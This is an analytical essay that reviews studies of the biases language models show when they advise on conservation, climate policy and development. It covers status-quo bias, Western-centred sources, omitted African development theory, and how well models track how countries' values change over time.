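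The method has weaknesses. Coders who start from a list of known biases are likely to find them. They must also judge whether a remedy is incremental, and a carbon tax could be a minor adjustment or an upheaval, depending on its rate. Word counts are a rough measure of blame, since a chatbot may mention governments because only they can pass laws. The most serious weakness is that no group of people answered the same 14 prompts. If most environmental scientists would also have started with regulation and clean technology, the chatbots were repeating a professional consensus, even if that consensus has faults.

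The two studies tested different models, released years apart, so together they don't show that models express strong concern but propose little. A fair test would ask one current model an open question about deforestation many times, and then ask whether it agrees that economies must stop growing to save forests. If the model agreed but had never raised the idea, its default answers would be omitting a view it endorses when asked.

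### Whose conservation evidence counts

Danilo Urzedo and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, looked more closely at the authorities behind ChatGPT's advice on restoring damaged ecosystems. For a 2024 paper, they asked it 30 questions 1,000 times each, according to CSIRO's *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*. The 30,000 answers covered who the experts are, which organizations matter and which techniques work.

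ChatGPT mentioned restoration in 145 countries, but low- and lower-middle-income countries, where about half the world's people live, supplied only 7% of the evidence. Indigenous and community projects supplied 2%. More than two-thirds of the answers relied on male academics at universities in the United States. More than half of the 265 organizations ChatGPT named were non-profits, mainly international ones such as the Worldwide Fund for Nature and The Nature Conservancy.

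The choice of sources may also affect which remedies ChatGPT proposes. Trees made up almost 92% of all mentions of plant life, and ChatGPT presented tree planting as the main way to get good results. Urzedo warns that planting trees can degrade the soil and make water scarcer in grassland, savannah and dryland, which make up much of the world's damaged land.

These percentages also need a baseline. If rich countries publish most of the research on restoration, a model that summarized it faithfully would produce a similar imbalance. Urzedo instead compares the percentages with official restoration pledges, most of which come from developing countries. By that standard, ChatGPT relied least on the places where much of the restoration is due to happen.

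The researchers later compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, asking each model 20 questions 1,000 times. GPT-4 invented fewer experts and mentioned 33 countries that GPT-3.5 Turbo had left out. The share of recommended experts based in the United States fell from 73% to 57%. But the balance between rich and poor countries barely changed, and high- and upper-middle-income countries still accounted for at least 88% of country mentions.

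Nobody appears to have repeated these counts on a 2026 model. For *Emerging Applications of Large Language Models in Ecology and Conservation Science*, Mammides, Gu and colleagues reviewed 123 documents and still listed the under-representation of minority voices as a concern, citing Urzedo's work. In June 2026, iAfrica published a similar warning about chatbots that suggest planting trees without considering savannah grasslands. Current models may do better because they can search the web, but they would still find the same lopsided literature.

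### The same policy, new or already in place

The word "incremental" was a problem in van der Ven's study because applying it depends on the coder's judgement. An experiment from October 2026 avoids this problem by keeping the policy the same and changing only whether it already exists. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada published it in *Environmental Research Communications*.

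In an example from ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer is considering a rule that would stop wind turbines while birds migrate, which would give up 1% of the emissions the turbines save. The chatbot advises against it. In the other version, the rule is already in force and the staffer is considering repealing it, and the chatbot advises keeping it.

The researchers combined four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two phrasings to make 24 scenarios. They ran each scenario with the trade-off set at every whole percentage from 1 to 100, once as a new plan and once as an existing one. This gave 4,800 prompts per chatbot and 28,800 responses from six chatbots. Another AI model sorted the responses into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

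The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% when it was new. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

The study also reports that the odds of advice to proceed were 7.5 times as high for existing plans. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the two percentages imply a ratio of only about 4.5. The published figure is probably higher because it compares answers within each dilemma. Suppose that calling a plan "existing" raises support from 10% to 50% in one dilemma and from 50% to 90% in another. The odds rise ninefold in each, but odds calculated from the averages, 30% and 70%, rise only 5.4-fold. "About twice as often" is the safer description for most purposes.

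The design has no neutral version in which neither option is already in place, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbots were defending old policies or resisting new ones. *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026) explains that experiments on this bias usually include such a version. A habit of saying no may also have contributed to the results, since in the turbine example the chatbot turned down whatever the staffer was considering. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes models whose answers to moral dilemmas depended on whether taking an action meant answering "yes" or "no", a bias that people did not show.

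The pattern was weaker in everyday advice. Across the whole project, the team sent 54,888 prompts to 11 models, including questions about cars, recipes and home heating. The chatbots were 4.1 times as likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, though the researchers call this result tentative. Recipes and heating advice showed no strong sign of the bias, with 40% of the recipes vegetarian or vegan and 21% of the heating advice favouring heat pumps.

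The chatbots' advice also varied with the user's location. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), they suggested electric cars more often to users in Norway, where most new cars are electric, than to users in Canada. In both countries, the chatbots suggested electric cars less often than buyers were already choosing them.

### Culture, caution or old text

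A preference for gradual change could be a cultural assumption about how societies improve. Van der Ven's results fit this idea fairly well, because the chatbots passed over remedies that Indigenous movements and post-growth writers regard as obvious. But seeing progress as growth doesn't imply a preference for gradual change. In Rostow's model, take-off transforms a country within a few decades, and East Asian planners deliberately rebuilt whole industries.

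The Waterloo results fit a cultural explanation less well. The chatbots' advice favored whatever was already in place, so the same tendency would protect a carbon tax in one country and a coal subsidy in another. Ecuador offers a test because its constitution already gives nature legal rights, which would be radical in most countries. If models advised Ecuador to keep those rights and Canada not to adopt them, their advice would simply be following existing law. If they advised Ecuador to drop the rights while supporting Canada's existing institutions, a cultural assumption would be the likelier explanation.

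Ordinary caution also explains part of the pattern. An existing policy has usually survived a political debate, and people have made plans around it, so an adviser who knows nothing else has some reason to leave it alone. Laypeople also tend to favour what already exists. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), published by Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, a large representative sample judged a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. Participants rated the same layout lower when it was planned than when it was already in place, and this difference affected their ratings more than whether they cycled or drove. Wynes himself thinks favouring the status quo may be good in proven medical advice.

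Caution should weaken as the stakes rise, though, because keeping a policy that gives up 1% of the emissions savings is much more reasonable than keeping one that gives up 90%. The Waterloo team tested every percentage from 1 to 100, so their data could be used to check whether the gap between old and new plans closes at the extremes. If the gap stayed wide, the preference would look more like a reflex than caution. PsyPost reports that the preference for inaction was stronger in models than in people, so human caution alone is unlikely to explain all of it.

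The third possibility is that models repeat the past because they learned from old text, which describes a world with fewer electric cars. This could explain why the chatbots' suggestions lagged behind sales in both Norway and Canada. Models also pick up biases they read about. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), researchers gave models papers on how people weigh losses against gains, and the models' own choices about lotteries shifted towards whatever behaviour the paper reported. It made little difference whether the paper had studied more than 10,000 people or fewer than 50. The papers were supplied in the prompt, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of what training on them would do.

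The recipe results don't fit this explanation well. Meat dishes are common in old cookery writing, yet two-fifths of the suggested recipes contained no meat. Old text may matter most where the world has changed quickly, as it has with cars. A simple check would be to give a model the latest car sales figures in the prompt. If the lag disappeared, the cause would be outdated information rather than a preference.

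Comparing models with human experts would help separate these explanations, but few such comparisons exist. The doctoral thesis *Climate in the Machine* found that models tend to exaggerate the effects of climate change relative to expert consensus. If that holds for current models, they could describe the problem as more severe than experts do while proposing remedies that are no more ambitious.

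A proper comparison would put van der Ven's open questions and the Waterloo dilemmas to environmental scientists, economists and restoration workers in several countries, including Ecuador and Malawi. Coders would then judge the answers without knowing which came from people. If experts everywhere favoured existing policies by a similar margin, professional caution would be enough to explain the models' preference for them. If experts in Quito often proposed rights for nature while those in Berlin and the models rarely did, the models' remedies would recognizably reflect the views of some places more than others.

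## Advice on how poor countries should develop

The chatbots in van der Ven's study took most of their evidence from scientists in industrialized countries and little from local knowledge. Two academics at South African universities noticed the same pattern in answers about development itself and drew a much stronger conclusion from it.

In *Insidious by Design*, McKenna and Tshuma (2026) gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot the same prompts between September 2025 and February 2026, almost always using the free versions. Most were requests for short stories about characters with South African names, but four were questions about development: how the "developed" and "underdeveloped" worlds differ, how countries in Africa can develop, what developing countries lack, and how aid agencies should operate on the continent. Each chatbot answered each of these questions once, for a total of 16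 answers.

The four chatbots gave very similar answers. To distinguish developed from underdeveloped countries, they all used output, infrastructure, life expectancy, literacy and other human development indicators. They warned that the terms were too simple but still used them. ChatGPT called "underdeveloped" problematic but kept the framing throughout, while Copilot made a table contrasting "strong, diversified, industrialized economies" with weak agricultural ones. They said developing countries need better governance, infrastructure, human capital (people's skills and health), a more diversified economy, technology and resilience to climate change. On aid, they all recommended local ownership, capacity building and accountability to the people who receive it.

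This checklist has several indicators for health and schooling as well as growth, so it is compatible with the low weight models gave to growth when scoring policy forecasts.

McKenna and Tshuma focused more on what the answers left out. No answer mentioned Walter Rodney, the Guyanese historian who argued in 1972 that Europe had made Africa poor by extracting its wealth. None drew on Samir Amin, the Egyptian economist who wanted poor countries to stop subordinating their economies to the world market. None mentioned *ujamaa*, the village socialism that Julius Nyerere introduced as president of Tanzania, or ubuntu economics. One answer, from Claude, mentioned the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, who argued in *Dead Aid* that aid harms Africa, but only to show that people disagree about aid.

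### From a missing name to an erased tradition

McKenna and Tshuma call this absence a form of "epistemicide", by which they mean a systematic failure to recognize a body of knowledge as knowledge at all. They do not number the steps of their argument, but it needs at least these:

1. The answers all rest on mainstream development economics.
2. They leave out African theories of development.
3. Those theories bear directly on the questions.
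4. The omission comes from how developers build the models, so it will recur.
5. Readers will take the mainstream view for all there is to know.

If all five hold, every such answer helps to erase the tradition it leaves out.

Sixteen answers are too few to establish a default with much precision. None mentioned Rodney, but if each had an independent 17% chance of doing so, all sixteen would still omit him about 5% of the time. Only four answers addressed how African countries can achieve development, and by the same 5% threshold, the chance for those could be as high as 53%. The data are therefore consistent with chatbots that cite Rodney in one answer out of ten. It is less likely that chance alone explains why four companies' chatbots mentioned none of so many thinkers.

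The free versions matter too, because companies often reserve their stronger models for paying users. An account's history can also change the answer, which came to light by accident with the story prompts. ChatGPT first put a character called Sioux McKenna in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When the real McKenna logged in to her own account, the character became a South African education researcher. ChatGPT might well have mentioned Rodney to a logged-in lecturer in African politics.

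McKenna and Tshuma analysed the answers themselves and report no independent coder. Anyone with the transcripts could confirm that a name is absent, but readers could disagree about whether the chatbots' use of the word "developed" was "entirely uncritical", as McKenna and Tshuma describe it. They call their findings suggestive, not definitive.

A short practical answer may not need to name theorists. McKenna and Tshuma don't report how often the chatbots named Western economists. If the chatbots named none, Amin's absence reflects a style of answering that leaves out names. McKenna and Tshuma also didn't put the questions to lecturers, officials or aid workers, so nobody knows how many people in Lilongwe or Johannesburg would have mentioned *ujamaa*.

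The ideas missing from the chatbots' answers are better evidence than the missing names. No answer about aid addressed whether aid agencies can bring about development. The chatbots briefly acknowledged colonialism, but none offered Rodney's explanation that the wealth of one "world" and the poverty of the other have a common cause. The checklist describes each world separately. Rodney's theory would have changed the answer to at least the first question.

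However, the missing thinkers do not belong to one school. Moyo mainly argues in her book that aid feeds corruption and dependence, although McKenna and Tshuma describe her key argument as a link between aid and colonialism. She recommends bonds, trade and foreign investment instead of aid. Rodney, a Marxist, would have rejected most of that programme.

McKenna and Tshuma infer that models omit African theory because it is too rare in the training text. They also accept that models can write about African thinkers when asked. Post-training can almost eliminate a framing that makes up a tenth of the training text, so the omission does not show how rare the theory is there.

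The last step is a claim about readers, but the study did not include any readers. A model that can explain Rodney's work on request does treat it as knowledge, so "epistemicide" is too strong a word. But a student who asks the obvious question may still not learn that a dispute exists, and so won't know what to ask next.

### Whether the checklist is common because it works

Chatbots can give the same advice because the evidence consistently supports it. If schools, electricity and higher incomes do make poor people better off, then four chatbots that recommend them are all correct.

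The best-known evidence on growth comes from a 2001 World Bank paper by David Dollar and Aart Kraay, which found that changes in the poorest fifth's share of national income are uncorrelated with changes in average income. In June 2026, John Burn-Murdoch cited their work in a *Financial Times* column as evidence of a tight link between growth and falling poverty. Parrique (2026), in *A response to the Financial Times*, objects that the finding concerns the poor's share of income. He reads it as showing that growth neither helps nor hurts the poor relative to everyone else, which does not prove that growth reduces poverty.

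That objection has a limit, because a constant share of a growing total does mean less poverty by any fixed standard. Suppose the poorest fifth receive 7% of a country's income and the average income is $1,800 a year. Their average is then 1,800 × 0.07 ÷ 0.20 = $630 a year, or about $1.73 a day. If average income doubles and their share stays at 7%, they have $3.45 a day, above the World Bank's extreme-poverty line of $3. Doubling takes about 14 years when income per person grows by 5% a year and 35 years at 2%. In Malawi, where output per person has been falling, the poor are getting poorer.

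Parrique, a degrowth economist at the University of Lausanne, also objects that about 3.7 billion people remain poor at a higher line of $8.30 a day, and that this number has barely changed in three decades. But the world's population has grown by more than 40% in that time, so the proportion who are poor has fallen from over 60% to about 45%. He adds that, by one estimate, only 1% of the increase in world spending between 2010 and 2020 reached the extremely poor. That is a good reason not to rely on growth in rich countries to help Malawians, but it is much weaker evidence about whether growth in Malawi would help them.

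His example of China is harder to answer. By the World Bank's old line of $1.90 a day, extreme poverty there fell from 88% in 1981 to zero in 2018. Sullivan and colleagues, whom Parrique cites, instead measured whether people could afford essential goods. By that standard, poverty averaged 5.6% in the 1980s and rose to 68% in 1995, after market reforms raised the price of essentials. For those years, the reforms appear to have helped the poor by the first measure and hurt them by the second.

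Health depends even less directly on growth. The demographer Samuel Preston showed in 1975 that people in richer countries live longer, but that rising incomes explained only a small part of the gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Parrique points to Kerala, which achieved the lowest infant mortality in India while still poor, and to Rwanda, which roughly doubled its life expectancy with the help of community health insurance. Rwanda is a weaker example than it looks, because its gain is measured from the aftermath of a genocide and its economy also grew fast.

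The evidence supports telling poor countries that growth usually raises poor people's incomes, and also supports spending on health without waiting for growth. The chatbots' list of what developing countries need is consistent with both, since it includes economic diversification and human capital.

The checklist is also too vague to be wrong. In 2008 an international commission led by the economist Michael Spence studied the 13 economies that had grown by an average of at least 7% a year for 25 years or more. The commission found common features, such as high investment and use of world markets, but declined to offer a formula. "Improve governance" and "diversify the economy" are goals that most governments already have. The World Bank's economists and South Korea's planners disagree about how to achieve them.

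The checklist is not plain free-market doctrine either. In all seven areas of economics that Lee and colleagues examined, including labour and financial regulation, models were more accurate at predicting findings that supported government intervention than findings that supported free markets.

### What Africans say they want

The African Union's Agenda 2063, one of the documents that McKenna and Tshuma wanted the chatbots to engage with, would have supported much of the checklist. African governments adopted it in 2015. The first of its seven aspirations is a prosperous Africa based on inclusive growth and sustainable development, and its first ten-year plan aimed for growth of at least 7% a year. Its flagship projects include a continental free-trade area, a high-speed rail network and a giant dam on the Congo.

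The checklist omits other parts of Agenda 2063, including its goals of political unity across the continent, a shared cultural identity, and an Africa that pays for its own development. An answer that drew on these goals would still recommend power stations, but would add that Africans should finance them together.

Governments wrote that document, so surveys are a better guide to what people want. Afrobarometer, a research network that polls people in more than 30 African countries, asks which problems governments should deal with first. Unemployment has regularly ranked first, and health care, roads and water have also ranked high. In its surveys from 2019 to 2021, about a third of respondents named the United States as the best model for their country's development, and about a fifth named China. The question asks people to pick a country to follow, so it may be less suitable for those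 who would rather not follow any.

These answers are consistent with the surveys on developmental idealism, in which people from Nepal to Malawi ranked countries much as the UN does. The WVS comes closer to measuring what people want. On its question about national aims, economic growth is the most common first choice in most countries, rich and poor.

Support for growth has limits, though. In 1992 Gallup asked people in 24 countries to choose between protecting the environment and economic growth, in much the same terms as the WVS question. Majorities in Mexico and Brazil put the environment first, as in Denmark and Norway, but only minorities in India and Nigeria did. The survey is old, but it counts against the idea that only rich people will give up growth for anything else.

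### Where those wants come from

Critics reply that such agreement proves little. Colonial schools taught that Europe was ahead, and donors later paid for plans written in the donors' vocabulary. From 1999 the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund required governments that wanted debt relief to write poverty reduction strategies. A national plan that resembles the Bank's thinking may therefore have been written to suit the Bank.

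McKenna and Tshuma rely here on the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni, who distinguishes academic freedom from epistemic freedom, "the right to think, theorise and develop one's own methodologies". He argues that African scholars have long supplied the raw data that Europeans and North Americans turned into concepts. If he is right, a survey that asks people to choose among those concepts will not reveal any others.

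This is a good reason not to assume that government plans reflect what people want. It is a weaker reason to doubt surveys, and a very weak one to doubt the most basic wants, since parents want their children to live whether or not they attended a colonial school. Outside influence more plausibly explains a wish to resemble the United States than a wish for a job.

The origin of a belief also doesn't settle whether it is true. Rodney took his doctorate in London, Amin studied in Paris and Nyerere in Edinburgh, and Marxism began in Europe. If European origins discredited the belief in growth, they would also discredit much of the missing tradition these three belong to. And a scholar who sets aside what Africans tell pollsters, on the grounds that others shaped their wishes, is deciding for them what they really want.

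Researchers could test the critics' claim. If people favour growth mainly because they have heard few alternatives, their support should fall once they hear a serious case for other aims. A group of Malawians could answer a survey, spend a weekend questioning a World Bank economist, a follower of ubuntu and a post-growth writer, and then answer the same survey again.

### The post-growth case

Post-growth writers argue that poor countries mainly need rich ones to take less. Parrique holds that poverty in much of the world is a problem of distribution, not production. The richest tenth of people own 75% of all wealth, while the poorest half own 2%. He cites an estimate by Hickel and Sullivan that about 30% of the world's current resource and energy use could give 8.5 billion people a decent standard of living.

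Economists have several objections to degrowth. Naudé (2023), in *We Already Live in a Degrowth World*, argues that the West has been close to degrowth since the 1970s, with bad results. When the economy stops growing, one group can gain only at another's expense, and politics becomes a fight over shares. Trust in government falls and people become less tolerant of migrants. He adds that slow growth and weak innovation reinforce each other. New firms' share of all American firms halved between 1978 and 2011, and research productivity in the United States has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. He doubts that such an economy could innovate enough to resolve an ecological crisis.

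The research productivity figure does not fit his story well. It covers the boom years of the 1950s and 1960s, so slow growth can't be the main reason for the decline. Supporters of degrowth would also distinguish a planned reduction, with redistribution, from stagnation in an economy that depends on growth. No rich country has tried the planned version, so neither side can show how it would turn out. Hickel and Sullivan's estimate is similarly limited, since it shows that enough resources exist but not how voters in rich countries would come to give them up.

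The two sides disagree less about poor countries than their tone suggests. Naudé accepts that degrowth writers want to shrink rich economies, not those of the Global South, and he largely shares their doubts that growth can be separated from material use. He thinks they are less accurate about growth and poverty. For Malawi, the two sides still disagree about how far to rely on growth, how much to provide directly, and what to demand of others.

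A chatbot's advice is one-sided on that last point if it lists only changes for poor countries to make at home. This may be because official documents are one-sided in the same way. Van Eynde and colleagues argue that economists need new kinds of economic model before post-growth scenarios can be included in the major assessment reports. Until then, a language model trained on those reports will have had few such scenarios to learn from.

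### When models advise officials and farmers

Governments in developing countries already appear to use AI-written text. South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment in early 2026, and the communications minister withdrew it within weeks. According to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), an internal inquiry had confirmed that some sources in the draft's reference list were fictitious. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) attributes the fictitious sources to AI. A model's default picture of progress could enter a national policy in the same way, and the policy could then become training text for later models. However, the false references do not show whose values the draft contained.

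A study of homelessness policy gives better evidence about models' values. In *What Would an LLM Do?* (2025), Le Coz, Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write nearly all of a set of dilemmas for charities, each with four possible policies, and reviewed the results by hand. They then compared the model's own choices with those of local experts. On ten dilemmas that named no city, the model's first choice matched that of an expert from South Bend, Indiana, six times, an expert from Barcelona four times, and an expert from Johannesburg twice. Guessing would produce two or three matches with each expert. On dilemmas set in Johannesburg, the model agreed with the two local experts 55% of the time on average, while the experts agreed with each other 50% of the time.

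Ten dilemmas and one expert per city are too few to prove an American default, and Le Coz and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. They also found that GPT-4.1 tended to choose policies that protect life and health from immediate danger, while the experts more often chose those that build skills, participation and ties with other people. For people living in their cars in South Bend, the model chose a guarded car park and the expert chose grants to create permanent rooms. All the options came from the capability approach, so advisers who share that picture of progress can still rank its parts differently.

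Advice to farmers does not fit a simple story of modernization either. Magalhaes, Singaraju and Koo, in *How accurately do the large language models (LLMs) powering chatbots respond*, asked five models questions that a woman farmer in India might send by WhatsApp. All five supported equality between men and women. Asked how to lighten women's work, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mainly suggested hand weeders and simple seed planters rather than power weeders and motorized sprayers. The researchers consider the suggested tools outdated. The models also tended to tell women that they could get land and credit, but did not address what stops them. In Indian households that own farmland, women are barely 14% of the landowners. The researchers recorded only short first replies, so a follow-up question might have brought out more.

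The advice that models give on pests depends heavily on the request. Wyckhuys (2025), in *General-purpose AI models can generate actionable knowledge on agroecological crop protection*, asked the free versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek for ways to control nine pests, weeds and diseases without chemicals. Both suggested many, but they also invented some organisms and references. He contrasts them with Virtual Agronomist, a GPT-based service for Kenyan farmers. It has raised yields by 40% to 90% for about $1.50 a season, but it promotes insecticide-coated seeds and sprays that he considers far from best practice. Farmers who trust the service may never hear of the non-chemical methods.

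### Separating facts, values and omissions

The Kenyan example contains three things that the word "bias" runs together. Whether the spray raises yields is a fact. Putting the harvest ahead of the insects is a value. Leaving out the other methods is an omission. A reader can separate them in any piece of advice by asking three questions of each line:

- Could evidence show this to be false, whatever one wants?
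- What would someone have to want for this to be a reason to act?
- Which alternative, defended by informed people in the countries concerned, would change the advice if the reader knew of it?

Each part also needs its own check. Facts can be checked against research, and current models do well where trials exist. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of economic studies, nearly all randomized trials, whose results came out after the models' training. Across 862 results, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. Vivalt does not report poor countries separately, and no trial can randomize a national industrial strategy, so this success may not extend to the larger items on the checklist. Models are also less reliable about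 how life feels in poor countries. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) reports that models predicted wellbeing less accurately where incomes and internet use were lower, and often misjudged how much income, unemployment and freedom matter to it.

Researchers can test whether a model's advice reflects a value by keeping the facts the same and changing the goal or the country. A model that recommends growth to both Malawi and Denmark is treating growth as good in itself. If it recommends growth only to Malawi, the advice may simply reflect the view that poor people need more income, which many Malawians would share. Favouring growth is a bias in a stronger sense if the model keeps recommending it to a user who has explained that something else matters more.

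Researchers can look for omissions by asking a model the same question many times and also asking local experts. If the experts often raise an alternative that rarely appears in the model's answers, the omission is a real gap. An alternative that hardly anyone raises may still deserve a mention, but its absence is not peculiar to the model.

The answer in the left column below is invented, but it is based on points McKenna and Tshuma found in the chatbots' replies about what developing countries need and how aid should work.

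| Line of the answer | Fact to check | Value assumed | Alternative left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Developing" is a contested term. | True | None yet | Who contests it, and why: Rodney's account of colonial extraction |
| 2. These countries need accountable government. | Richer countries score better on governance; economists dispute which causes which | Citizens should be able to control their rulers | Debts, trade rules and foreign firms that limit what any government can do |
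| 3. They need roads, power and internet access. | Firms and clinics work better with reliable power; returns vary by project | The gains outweigh the loss of land and habitat | Asking the people who live there for consent, and nature's own claims, as in buen vivir |
| 4. They should educate girls to raise productivity. | Schooling usually raises earnings | Output is the reason to educate girls | Education as a freedom in itself, as Sen argued; African feminists' own aims |
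| 5. They should diversify so that their economies can grow. | Rich countries usually export a wider range of goods; the route there is in dispute | Growth is the goal | *Ujamaa*; Amin's break with the world market; lower consumption in rich countries |
| 6. Aid should support locally owned plans. | Results differ by programme | Local people should decide, but within an aid relationship | Ending aid, as Moyo proposed |

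Little in the first column is false. Most of the values appear in the reasons, such as "to raise productivity" in line 4. A reader who cares about girls' freedom would make the same recommendation for a different reason, so valuing productivity does no harm until money runs short and a ministry closes the schools with the lowest economic return.

Several of the omissions in the last column concern causes outside the country, which Rodney, Amin and the post-growth writers all discuss. These omissions are more likely to reflect a systematic gap than the absence of any one name. They would also be easy to fix. Line 5 needs one more sentence, saying that exporting more than raw materials has helped many countries raise incomes, but that some African economists would first loosen the ties to the world market that they think keep a country exporting raw materials.

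## Whether models assume that all societies change in the same direction

The chatbots that McKenna and Tshuma questioned described "developed" and "underdeveloped" as too simple but still used them. Both words imply that societies change in a particular direction. Karl Marx claimed that economically developed societies show less developed ones their future. Inglehart and Baker's *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* calls him the most influential proponent of modernization theory.

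Direction is a separate part of a picture of progress because a model could describe every country accurately today and still assume, as Marx did, that they are all changing in the same direction. For example, it might correctly report how religious Indians and Swedes are, but also predict that Indians will come to resemble Swedes. Thornton (2005), in *Reading History Sideways*, describes how European and American scholars made this assumption from the eighteenth century to the mid-twentieth. They believed that all societies pass through the same stages, so they studied distant peoples of their own time to learn about Europe's past.

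A model's accuracy about the present is also weak evidence that it knows how societies change. Johnson notes that countries' positions on the Inglehart–Welzel map correlate at above 0.9 from one survey round to the next. A model relying on an old map would therefore still look accurate.

### Forty countries over two decades

The most direct test is *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, which Yalda Daryani, Miranda Bogen and Madeleine Daepp published in September 2026. They chose 40 countries that the WVS had surveyed at least three times between about 1999 and 2023, giving 134 combinations of country and survey round. They placed each combination on the map using people's actual answers.

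They then asked four models (Qwen3.6-Plus, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.5) to estimate what share of a population would choose each answer to the same questions. The models were describing other people, not giving opinions of their own, so the results show how they portray societies and not which values they favour. The questions came with one of three descriptions of the population:

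- "a population of adults", with no country or year;
- adults living in a named country;
- adults living in a named country in the year of a particular survey.

The researchers asked each model each question ten times, averaged the answers and plotted them on the same map. The error is the distance from the model's point to the country's latest surveyed position. Countries lie within about 0.7 of the centre on each axis, and the average country is 0.40 from the centre. Tao and colleagues scaled their map differently, so their distances aren't comparable with these.

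When no country was named, the average error was between 0.49 and 0.62. Placing every country at the centre of the map would have produced an error of only about 0.40, so the models' "population of adults" was not a world average. GPT-5.5 and Claude placed this population closest to where they placed Argentina, Gemini closest to where it placed Uruguay, and Qwen closest to where it placed Taiwan. The United States was among the five closest countries for every model except Claude.

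Naming the country cut the error by 0.32 to 0.38, leaving an error of 0.15 for Gemini, 0.18 for Claude, 0.19 for GPT-5.5 and 0.24 for Qwen. The models were most accurate about Iran and least accurate about Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries they were least accurate about. Daryani and colleagues point out that most of these countries' languages are well represented online, so a shortage of text probably doesn't fully explain the errors.

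Three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression, by 0.12 for Qwen, 0.09 for GPT-5.5 and 0.04 for Claude. Gemini did not. On the traditional-secular axis, only Qwen placed countries too close to the secular end. The other three placed them slightly too close to the traditional end, by about 0.05, which should not happen if they simply rated every country as more modern than it is.

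### How far models moved each country

When the prompt names a year, a model's answers for successive surveys form a path across the map, which the researchers compared with the country's real path. Net displacement is the straight-line distance from the start of a path to its end. Ten countries, including Germany, Turkey, Brazil and Thailand, had moved along a clear and fairly straight path. For a typical country in this group, Claude captured 45% of the real net displacement, Gemini 56%, GPT-5.5 58% and Qwen 68%.

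By contrast, the models overstated change in countries that had barely changed. Russia, Colombia, the Philippines and Cyprus had a median displacement of 0.097, while the models moved them by between 0.113 and 0.170. Four countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and the size of the group depends on the researchers' cutoff for stability. A somewhat stricter cutoff would have left two countries in the group, and a looser one at least twelve.

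The models scored better on direction, but a model could score well without any information about a country's history. For 83% to 92% of the countries that had changed, the models' shift was within 90 degrees of the real one. Nearly all the countries in the sample had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so moving every country that way would produce a high score.

### The shuffled-steps test

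To test whether models captured more than the general trend, Daryani and colleagues checked whether the models placed each country's changes at the right time. They split each path into steps from one survey to the next, then compared each model step with the real one using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The timing signal is the average cosine with the model's steps in their original order minus the average after shuffling them into other orders.

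Suppose a country moves towards self-expression between its first and second surveys, and then the same distance towards secular values between its second and third. Model A predicts half of each change in each period, while Model B predicts the actual changes. Both models predict the correct final position, so their net displacement is the same, but the shuffle distinguishes them.

| | Match in true order | Match with steps swapped | Average of the two orders | Timing signal |
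|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, which knows only the trend | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Model B, which knows the country's history | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Swapping Model A's steps changes nothing because they are identical. Swapping Model B's steps removes its entire match, but its signal is only 0.5 because the average includes the true order. The test is weak for most of the countries in the study because their three surveys give only two steps. It works better for the 14 countries with four surveys, whose three steps can go in six orders.

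The real models were much closer to Model A.

| Model | Match in true order | Average match after shuffling | Timing signal, 36 countries | Timing signal, 14 countries with four surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.404 | 0.281 | 0.123 | 0.204 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.085 | 0.158 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.288 | 0.240 | 0.049 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.003 | 0.028 |

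Only Gemini's signal held in every check. Claude's was barely statistically significant across the 36 countries and lost significance when the researchers removed nine countries with missing questions. GPT-5.5 showed a significant signal only in the countries with four surveys. Qwen never showed one, although it captured more of the change in the ten steadily changing countries than any other model. The amount of change a model predicts for a country is therefore a poor guide to whether it gets the timing right.

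### Countries that turned back

Countries that reverse course are the hardest case for a model that predicts steady movement in one direction. The researchers identified six: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. They measured the turn angle at each survey between the first and the last, where 0° means continuing straight and 180° means doubling back. The six real reversals ranged from 129° to 169°.

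Four models and six countries gave 24 chances to reproduce a reversal. In seven of them, the model's path turned by at least 120° at the right survey. Only four of those seven paths also covered at least half the distance that the country had covered around the turn: Claude's and GPT-5.5's for Japan, GPT-5.5's for Indonesia and Gemini's for Jordan. Claude's path for Zimbabwe turned by 150° at the right survey but covered only 19% of the distance found in the surveys.

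If the models' steps pointed in random directions, a third of the turns, or eight out of 24, would be 120° or sharper. Seven sharp turns are therefore no evidence that the models had information about these reversals. Some of the failures do look like an assumption of steady progress. At South Korea's 129° reversal, GPT-5.5 turned by 2° and Qwen by 7°, and both moved the country at least three-quarters of the real distance. Claude's median turn across the six countries was 128°, compared with 37° to 58° for the other models.

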